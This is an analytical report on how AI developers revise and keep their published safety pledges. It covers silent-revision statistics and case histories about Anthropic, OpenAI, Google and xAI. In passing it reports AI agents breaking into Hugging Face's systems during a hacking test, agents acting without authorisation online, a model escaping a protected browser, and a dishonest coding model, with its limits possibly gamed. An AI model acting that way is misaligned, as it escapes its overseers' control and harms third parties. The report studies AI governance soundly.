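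A commitment, in this study, is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change to it is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger that activates it
- who has to act
- how strongly it binds the company
- what the company will disclose
- what the company must do after a particular result

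Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because that list defines the scope, but not if it begins with "for example".

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. The change is announced if that reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It is partially announced if the account identifies the commitment, or the class it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise, it is silent. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, then

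strict silent revision rate = (S + P)/M

lenient silent revision rate = S/M

Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve traced pairs. The other four pairs were revisions by xAI, which published no account. The eight pairs with accounts contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and another 134 were partially announced. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is therefore 30 percent, and the strict rate, which adds the partially announced ones, is 64 percent (252/392).

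| Revision | Company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% | 42% |
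| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Itemised changelogs did slightly better than narrative announcements, with a strict rate of 61 percent compared with 70 percent, but eight pairs are too few to distinguish that gap from chance. Zhu also finds that accounts with more items tend to have lower strict rates (a rank correlation of −0.58). This is weak support for longer lists, because the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes to be covered.

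The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient rate. An earlier round of coding gave a strict rate of 67 percent and a lenient rate of 53 percent. Zhu then re-examined the disputed entries and reclassified many from silent to partially announced, which cut the lenient rate to 30 percent but barely changed the strict rate.

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Versions of Claude helped with the first coding and carried out the reliability checks. Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study and accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. In a sample of 50 entries, two Claude models that had not done the original coding agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. On whether a change was announced, their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements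 were about whether a change was fully or only partially announced. Even so, the models' strict rates for the sample were 52 and 55 percent, fairly close to Zhu's 58 percent.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Zhu has no comparable figures for standards in other industries, so it is unclear whether AI companies are unusually quiet about their revisions.

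### Anthropic's change from version 2.2 to 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision made the most material changes. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old text and found that the company had weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them and strengthened 4. It had also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes. In its account of the revision, Anthropic announced 28 of these changes, partially announced 31 and left out 27. On the strict reading, which counts partially announced changes as silent, 58 of the 86 were silent.

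The announced changes include the removal of the pause pledge, which Anthropic attributed largely to the difficulty of meeting such requirements alone. They also include the removal of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. Anthropic had not mentioned that promise, but it had told readers that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu counted this statement as notice of all such changes. This reading is generous, so even the strict rate is somewhat lenient toward companies.

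Anthropic only partially announced a change to the trigger for a full safety assessment. The old policy required one after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but not that it had removed the old trigger.

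Anthropic made some changes without announcing them, such as dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without connecting the two in its account of the changes.

In its own comparison, GovAI also found that Anthropic had dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's risk categories without explaining why in the new text. But GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguards. The changes weakened what the company had pledged to do about more capable models in future.

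The silent revision rate gives every material change equal weight, so removing the pause pledge counts the same as changing a reporting detail. The removal was the most controversial change in this revision, but it was also among the best explained. Although the strict rate was 67 percent, someone who cared only about the pause pledge would have learned of its removal from the announcement.

### Redlines, changelogs and archives

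A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes them. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0.

Zhu checked one redlined revision in full, Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026. The redline contains 15 blocks of edits, nine of which produce five material changes (four weakenings and an addition). Someone who read only the changelog and version history would have missed one of these changes and learned only part of another.

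Anthropic said version 3.1 made two minor clarifications that didn't significantly change the policy's substance, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. One clarified that the threshold for AI-assisted research means doubling the pace of overall AI progress, not researchers' productivity. The pace of progress is probably harder to double, since research also depends on computing power. Anthropic's description is hard to reconcile with Zhu's count of four weakenings, but anyone can check both against the redline.

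A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they make a commitment stronger or weaker. For a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, it might also mark nearly every line. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would go further than the explanations California and the European Union now require.

Even a good changelog is hard to check without the old text. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three. Companies also sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them harmless, but Meta's narrowed the scope of its whole framework. It deleted the words "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

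Outside archives can catch such changes. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes one such archive, a public dashboard that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Anyone who has both texts can find a silent change, and language models should make this work easier, as they did for Zhu. In the earlier example, an archive that caught every rewrite would raise the limit from 0.51 to at most 1.71. Raising it further would require audiences to react more strongly to the rewrites they notice.

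### Which way the changes go

Across the twelve pairs, Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text.

Two of Zhu's choices raise the share of weakenings. Zhu counts a change that strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another as a weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share falls from 75 to 70 percent. Zhu also leaves out 173 new commitments that companies added. If all of those count as strengthenings, weakenings make up about 48 percent of all material changes.

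Developers have also been less open about weakening their pledges than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. The difference runs the same way in seven of the eight pairs, though in one of those it is only two percentage points. A standard test gives p = 0.022, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the test wrongly treats changes in the same revision as independent.

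On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears: 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings count as silent. So companies refer to weakened commitments about as often as strengthened ones, but are less likely to make clear how the weakened ones changed. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 it replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", which is much vaguer, while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions.

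Zhu draws no conclusions about motive. The people who write changelogs may be more interested in the new measures they worked on. About half of the changes that strengthened a pledge also went unmentioned, and companies have no obvious reason to hide those.

### Learning or retreat

Much of the weakening has an innocent explanation. Companies wrote their first frameworks with little experience, and some rules turned out to be badly designed. Karnofsky describes version 3.0 as mainly a correction of design flaws. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. Punishing revisions can therefore encourage companies to promise less in the first place.

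One of Anthropic's early revisions to its pledge could be read as either learning or retreat. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. The reason is sensible and Anthropic reported the lapse voluntarily, but the change also relaxed the rule the company had just broken.

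The direction of successive revisions could help separate the two. If companies are correcting honest mistakes, they should find some of the original rules too lax and others too strict. Weakenings might outnumber strengthenings at first if companies were too optimistic in 2023, but one thorough revision should correct most of that. Google DeepMind's record fits this pattern, with weakenings falling from 74 percent of the traced changes in version 3.0 to 38 percent in version 3.1. Anthropic's does not, with weakenings making up 82 percent of the traced changes in version 2.0, 93 percent in version 3.0, and all four changes to existing commitments in version 3.1. These are very few revisions, though, and a pledge can also become harder to keep because the models or the competition have changed.

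The timing of a change can also suggest why a company made it. In May 2025, Anthropic first put into effect its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier for more capable models. That same month, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. A company backing away from its commitments would weaken a standard just before having to meet it, but a company that was learning might do the same, because people often discover what is wrong with a standard by trying to meet it. Karnofsky argues that changing a policy at the last possible moment sends a worse signal than revising it earlier on principle, and gives this as one reason for not delaying version 3.0.

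Internal records would be better evidence. An inspector could check whether staff had argued for a revision before the company had a model that made the old pledge burdensome, and whether they had evidence that the old rule was failing. It would also help to compare burdensome pledges with ones that are easy to keep. A company that revises its pledges only because of what it has learned should loosen a reporting rule about as readily as an equally flawed rule that could delay a release. Zhu's codes don't record how burdensome each commitment would be, so they can't be used to test this.

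The replacement for a pledge also matters. Anthropic introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals in version 3.0. GovAI thought these helped compensate for the lost pause pledge, but noted that the company sets the goals and judges its own progress. A replacement is better evidence that the developer has learned something if it addresses the same danger as the old pledge and outsiders can check it at least as easily.

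Companies could also make their motives matter less by delaying when a weaker revision takes effect. If the weaker text applied only to models whose development began after its publication, a company couldn't use it to permit something it was already tempted to do. In the example at the start, the limit for such temptations would rise from 1.71 back to 9. A company correcting a genuine mistake would have to follow the old rule a little longer, but it could still tighten its rules immediately.

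## Case histories: pledges that stood in the way of a release

The wording of a pledge matters most when keeping it would delay or stop a model. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge before it could delay a model. OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a model despite objections that their own rules required more than they had done. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its work on a powerful model, apparently as its rules required.

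### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic's old pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them simply because another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was unconditional.

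The pledge wasn't holding up any particular model when version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the danger of one developer pausing while others race ahead had not yet arisen. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar.

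Karnofsky thought this prospect was already distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could badly damage the company with little visible benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result, but outsiders can't check that. His admission of pressure deserves some weight because it is unflattering to the company, though it also supports the revision he was defending.

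The same problem affects any if-then pledge in which the developer runs its own tests. The more a positive result would hurt the developer, the more the developer gains from a negative one. Anthropic dealt with this by removing the harmful consequences of a positive result. It could instead have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, which would have taken the decision away from the people under pressure. Version 3.0 takes only a small step toward this. It requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, the reviewer only comments on the company's conclusions.

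Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause wouldn't have made the world safer. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some rivals not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone and that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

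GovAI largely accepts this argument but points out that, with the change, Anthropic gave up a credible way to signal that it considered the danger serious. A pause would have sent that signal and might have pushed governments to act. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable while releasing the model anyway won't have the same effect. GovAI also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused. If so, the old pledge gave people false confidence, and concern for its reputation wouldn't have been enough to make Anthropic keep it.

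According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief executive and board approved the change unanimously. Some critics lost trust in the company, but it stayed at the top of the Future of Life Institute's rankings. The change therefore did the company little visible harm compared with a pause that might have lasted years.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

A developer can also keep the text of a pledge and interpret it narrowly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. The Decoder, a technology news site, explained that OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development if a model reaches Critical. According to the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, hacking is the only category that also triggers safeguards against misalignment,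 meaning a model acting against the wishes of the people running it.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, argues that this rating should have triggered the misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's safety framework. According to the group, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

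OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading was sincere, it makes the pledge much weaker. If a rule applies only to models with a certain ability, and nobody can measure that ability well, the developer has to decide what to assume. Here, OpenAI assumed that the safeguards weren't required. Six months later, it did the opposite with Astra, tightening its controls because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

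Courts often interpret an unclear contract against its drafter, but no court or other independent body settles what a safety framework means before a model is released. OpenAI could have clarified the rule in advance, which would at least have been an open revision. Instead, it explained afterwards what it had meant, and so avoided both admitting a breach and announcing a weaker pledge.

Outsiders learned of the gap because OpenAI disclosed it, but the disclosure didn't appear until page 29. The critics couldn't make OpenAI delay the release. People who are unsure how to read the rule can't easily tell whether OpenAI broke its word, so they have little reason to withdraw their trust.

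By July, the danger the rule addressed was no longer hypothetical. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This doesn't show that stronger safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented the break-in, which involved an unreleased model whose safeguards OpenAI had lowered for testing.

### A week of Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Midas Project, Google's framework commits it to new safety evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

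The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests, which had shown that Deep Think was safe enough to release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with separate safety documentation. The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that for seven days people were using a model whose evaluations Google hadn't published.

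This inference is plausible but not proven, because a company can raise a model's score considerably by letting it reason for longer, without changing the underlying model. But the passage the Midas Project quotes refers to performance, so a jump from 31 to 85 percent might require a new evaluation even if the underlying model was the same. Google could answer that a new mode isn't a "model update", or that a reasoning test measures few dangerous capabilities.

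The quoted passage also commits Google to evaluating its models, but does not commit it to publishing the results by a certain date. If Google ran additional tests before the launch, it may have kept this pledge, and the stronger criticism is that its first answer was incomplete. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran them, because the tests were not released with the claim.

Companies advertise high scores, so outsiders could easily see that performance had improved. This makes a pledge that depends on improved performance easier to monitor than one that depends on a secret test. But it was much harder to see whether Google had done what the pledge required in response.

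If the missing evaluation was the one that Google published with Gemini 3.1 Pro, waiting for it would have delayed Deep Think by only about a week. Google must have expected the harm to its reputation to matter even less than that delay, unless it sincerely believed that its existing evaluations were enough. Critics complained after the launch, and the 3.1 documentation soon made their complaint out of date.

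### Grok and the 50 percent limit

xAI made a much more precise pledge. In August 2025, six months after the deadline for frameworks that companies had accepted in Seoul, it published the first full version of its own. The Midas Project reports that it included a numerical limit. If a model lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay truthful under pressure, xAI would not deploy it.

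One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a reported MASK score of 71.9 percent. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The Midas Project objects that coding agents arguably pose a greater risk of getting out of control, because they take actions as well as answering questions.

xAI's position has some merit. MASK tests statements, and a model that fixes software might be useful and fairly safe even if it often gives false answers under pressure. But that is a reason to write an exception into the framework, which xAI had published only a week earlier. Honesty also matters in coding, because a programmer relies on a coding agent to report honestly what it changed and whether its tests passed.

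This dispute gave outsiders better evidence than any other over whether a developer had followed its own rules. They could check the main claim in a minute, using a number, a limit and two dates. xAI released the coding model anyway. The Future of Life Institute later lowered the company's grade from D to F, but the grade covers dozens of indicators, so the drop can't be attributed to one model.

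In the earlier formulas, the value of trust multiplies everything else, so a high detection rate can't deter a developer whose audiences don't expect it to be careful. The case is consistent with xAI having had little reputation for safety to lose, although xAI could also have misjudged how people would react.

xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. (The Midas Project calls this an "honesty rate", but it must mean the rate of lying, since the pledge limits only that.) Perhaps the limit led xAI to train a more truthful model, as a pledge should. But a developer can also adjust a model until it narrowly passes one test, without making it more honest elsewhere. A second honesty test that xAI didn't know about in advance could help distinguish these possibilities.

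### OpenAI slows down for Astra

A pledge seems to have worked in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that its model Astra might be Critical for hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) wrote that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to slow down because of what its own AI could do.

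OpenAI's own publications make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Reinforcement learning, mentioned below, is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the break-in at Hugging Face | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, including some training for Astra | To secure its research systems and expand monitoring |
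| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security controls, and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, with many other Astra tasks still paused | To test its safeguards and the model's behaviour on a smaller scale |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run that it had paused | The new requirements were in place |
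| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release | Further tests, in which Astra broke out of a well-protected browser |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | – |

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. But it linked this pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which didn't involve Astra. Only the extra monitoring and the pause on work that didn't meet the new controls followed directly from Astra's possible rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the rating as reasons for the wider slowdown, so it isn't possible to say how much of it was due to the pledge.

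OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first announcement. It wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitored. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI also restricted the standard version, which refuses advanced hacking tasks, while a group of testers gets more access. OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

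These burdens are real, but OpenAI had considerable freedom to decide how large they would be. When the 2025 framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical models. Another critique, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, took the top of the older scale to mean "do not train further". In 2026, OpenAI set the requirements while working to meet them, then judged for itself that it had met them. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but The Decoder reports that management makes the final decision. OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

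Some information came from outside OpenAI. The victim of the break-in could give its own account, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The training pauses are harder to verify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had told the government about its plan to delay the release, but that does not confirm that any training had stopped.

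The weeks of delay for Astra are far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old pledge might require. That fits the theory that reputation can enforce a pledge when the temptation to break it is small. The dispute over Deep Think fits the theory less well if only a week was at stake.

OpenAI also had reasons to slow down besides protecting its reputation. It had just lost control of its own agents, and putting a more capable model into the same research systems would have been reckless even without a pledge. The government was paying attention, and a California law now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The Midas Project has since accused OpenAI of breaking that law, which the company denies. Describing a model as too capable for ordinary safeguards also helps advertise it.

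Karnofsky had written in February that he didn't believe any leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. The Astra case is at most a partial counterexample. OpenAI slowed down only briefly, and perhaps mainly because of the break-in.

### Pausing without a pledge

Anthropic's conduct later in 2026 is a useful comparison because it no longer had a general pledge to pause. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised action on the internet.

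Anthropic went further in November. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Both reports rely on an essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.

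Anthropic paused training without a pledge, so OpenAI might have done the same. Similar incidents at the two companies are a simpler explanation for the pauses than either company's framework. But years of work on frameworks may have given both companies the tests, staff and habits that made a pause possible. Anthropic's restraint also fits a broader version of the reputational argument, since a company may want people to think it careful whether or not it has promised anything specific.

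Amodei still rejects a general halt. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him as calling it infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that it could be built safely, Amodei writes, "we would stop". This resembles the old pledge, but the condition is now a belief held by the company's leaders, so nobody outside could show that it had been met. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants developers to pause as soon as possible and governments to seek an international agreement.

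### Pledges that depend on rivals

Both Karnofsky and Kaplan objected to promises that bind one developer whatever the others do. A developer can address this objection by making its pledge conditional on its rivals' behaviour. OpenAI added such a condition to its framework in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase.

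Anthropic's current policy contains three such commitments. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's earlier exception.

| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, and will press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if overall risk doesn't rise |
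| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | It will match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
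| Anthropic, 2026 | A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |

A conditional pledge is easier to keep. In the earlier example, audiences detect 30 percent of breaches, and reputation deters breaches worth up to 1.55 to the developer. Suppose that cutting corners is worth 1 while rivals are careful, but 3 once a careless rival starts taking customers. An unconditional pledge will fail at that point, and the developer may break it in secret. With a conditional pledge, the developer can relax its safeguards openly and remain trustworthy about everything else. People can also plan better if they know in advance what conditions will end a pledge.

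A conditional pledge might even encourage rivals to behave well, because a developer that will stay careful only while others do gives them a reason to be careful. In the race simulations by Han and colleagues, teams that started safe and then copied their rival helped safety to spread in long races but made no difference in short ones. However, those teams could see each other's moves perfectly, while real developers can't see how well their rivals guard model weights or what they do with unreleased models.

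The main objection to a conditional pledge is that the least careful developer can free all the others from it. Suppose a pledge applies only while all eleven other companies with published frameworks keep comparable safeguards, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so. The pledge then has about a 31 percent chance (0.9¹¹) of still applying. If one of the eleven is reckless, with only a 10 percent chance, the figure falls to about 3.5 percent, even though the other ten are as careful as before. A company with no framework could have the same effect.

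If one developer wrongly concludes that a rival has cut corners, it may relax its own safeguards, which gives the rival a real reason to do the same. Each developer also decides for itself whether the condition for relaxing its safeguards has been met, and it would save money if it had.

OpenAI's requirement that overall risk must not increase should limit this, but each company could claim to have met it while safeguards disappeared across the industry. Once one company has released a model that helps hackers, a second such model may seem to add very little danger, and a third even less. GovAI makes a similar point about Anthropic's old exception, which would have given the company a reason to argue that its own model added little risk.

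Companies know very little about one another's safeguards, so it matters a lot what a pledge requires when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's clause keeps the normal requirements in force unless a rival has visibly released something dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 commitments to delay, by contrast, apply only if the company has clear evidence that it is far ahead, or strong evidence that all its closest competitors are careful. Without such evidence, the commitments don't require Anthropic to delay. If it had kept the 2024 arrangement, uncertainty would have left the stronger safeguards in place.

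A developer could also make any use of its exception easy to notice and embarrassing. METR's original proposal for safety frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, allowed a company to continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks. But the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now doubts that such an announcement would achieve much. He expects that, in the current political climate, nobody would be particularly alarmed, and other developers would learn that they could drop their own commitments just as easily.

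OpenAI didn't invoke its clause in its three posts about Astra before the release. The pauses that summer suggest that developers can also influence each other for the better. Anthropic stopped some of its training soon after OpenAI did, although neither had promised to follow the other. Anthropic had problems with its own agents, but pausing was probably easier after a major competitor had done so.

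### The pledges that nobody hears about

Well-known cases are a poor guide to how often developers keep their word. The Midas Project, which looks for violations, has criticised the developer in all five of these cases. When a developer quietly keeps a pledge, there is usually nothing to report. Engineers might find that a safeguard is too weak, spend three weeks fixing it and release the model later than planned. Most release dates are secret until the last moment, so outsiders wouldn't know about the delay.

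Suppose developers have faced 40 decisions in which keeping a pledge would have delayed a model, and they kept it 36 times and broke it publicly four times. Outsiders would see only the four broken pledges. They would see the same thing if developers had secretly broken the other 36. Five case histories can't distinguish between these possibilities or show whether breaches are becoming more common.

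Companies also choose which good behaviour to publicise. OpenAI told the public about Astra, but it might have kept quiet about a pause that revealed an embarrassing weakness.

Karnofsky describes a pledge that had an effect without causing a public dispute. He believes Anthropic made its models much more resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons than it would have without its policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and the public goal gave them a reason to cooperate. Staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change in the next update to a published report. Karnofsky isn't impartial, and he isn't sure the results justified all the effort, but in this case reputation worked as its advocates hope it will. The effect depended on employees wanting to avoid embarrassment, and the company never had to hold back a model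 for long.

A log of release decisions would be better evidence than scandals or recollections. If a developer recorded each time its framework required a new safeguard or a delay, and what it then did, an outside inspector could count the pledges kept as well as those broken. The inspector could also check whether the company was more likely to keep a pledge when the delay was short.

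## Customers and investors: market and survey evidence

In most of the cases above, critics objected and the developer carried on. Customers and investors can more easily make a breach expensive because they provide the developer's money. But they have to know about the breach and care about it, and the developer has to lose more from their response than it gained from the breach.

### Why trust has to earn a margin

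Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much a seller must earn from its customers before the fear of losing them keeps it honest. In their model, a seller can save money in the short term by cutting quality, but customers who discover a bad product never come back. If the price only covers the cost of the good product, the seller makes no profit on those customers and loses nothing when they leave. The price must therefore include a premium large enough for future profits to outweigh the saving.

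In the earlier formulas, the saving is the temptation and the premium is the value of trust. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping some safety work. If every breach comes to light and δ is 0.9, customers' trust must be worth about $1.1 million per period to deter the developer from skipping the work. If outsiders detect 30 percent of breaches and raise false alarms 5 percent of the time, the trust must be worth $6.4 million per period. If the race also has a 30 percent chance of ending in each period, the required value rises to about $25 million.

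Only profits that depend on trust count towards these figures. If customers pay a high price for a model because it writes the best code, they will probably keep paying after its developer breaks a safety pledge, so a large profit margin doesn't necessarily give the developer a reason to keep its pledges.

High premiums also attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, sellers then compete by spending on things that would be worthless without loyal customers, such as advertising a brand name. This spending works like a deposit that a seller forfeits if it cheats.

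*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and had third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion. One quarter's loss doesn't remove the incentive to protect a reputation, since later profits matter too. If customers left and Anthropic couldn't transfer the capacity to someone else, it would still have to pay for it, so these spending commitments make customers' trust more valuable. But they also make it harder to hold back a model that would bring in revenue.

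### When the harm falls on other people

Klein and Leffler's customers, like the restaurant's diners, suffer from the bad product themselves, but many AI safety pledges protect people who aren't customers.

Suppose a safeguard against biological weapons costs each of a million customers $5 a year, through higher prices and wrongly refused requests. It prevents $100 million in expected harm, spread evenly over 300 million people. The total benefit is 20 times the total cost, but each customer loses $5 and gains only about 33 cents. Customers who consider only their own interests will prefer a provider without the safeguard, even if they know exactly what the safeguard does. The Californian drivers who returned to lenient emissions inspectors were in a similar position, since other people breathed most of the pollution.

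Customers have more reason to care about pledges that protect them directly. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files wants a developer that tests its agents carefully, and may treat a good safety record as a sign of a reliable product. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising safety. This gives Anthropic a reason to prevent accidents its customers would notice, but much less reason to pause training or protect model weights from spies.

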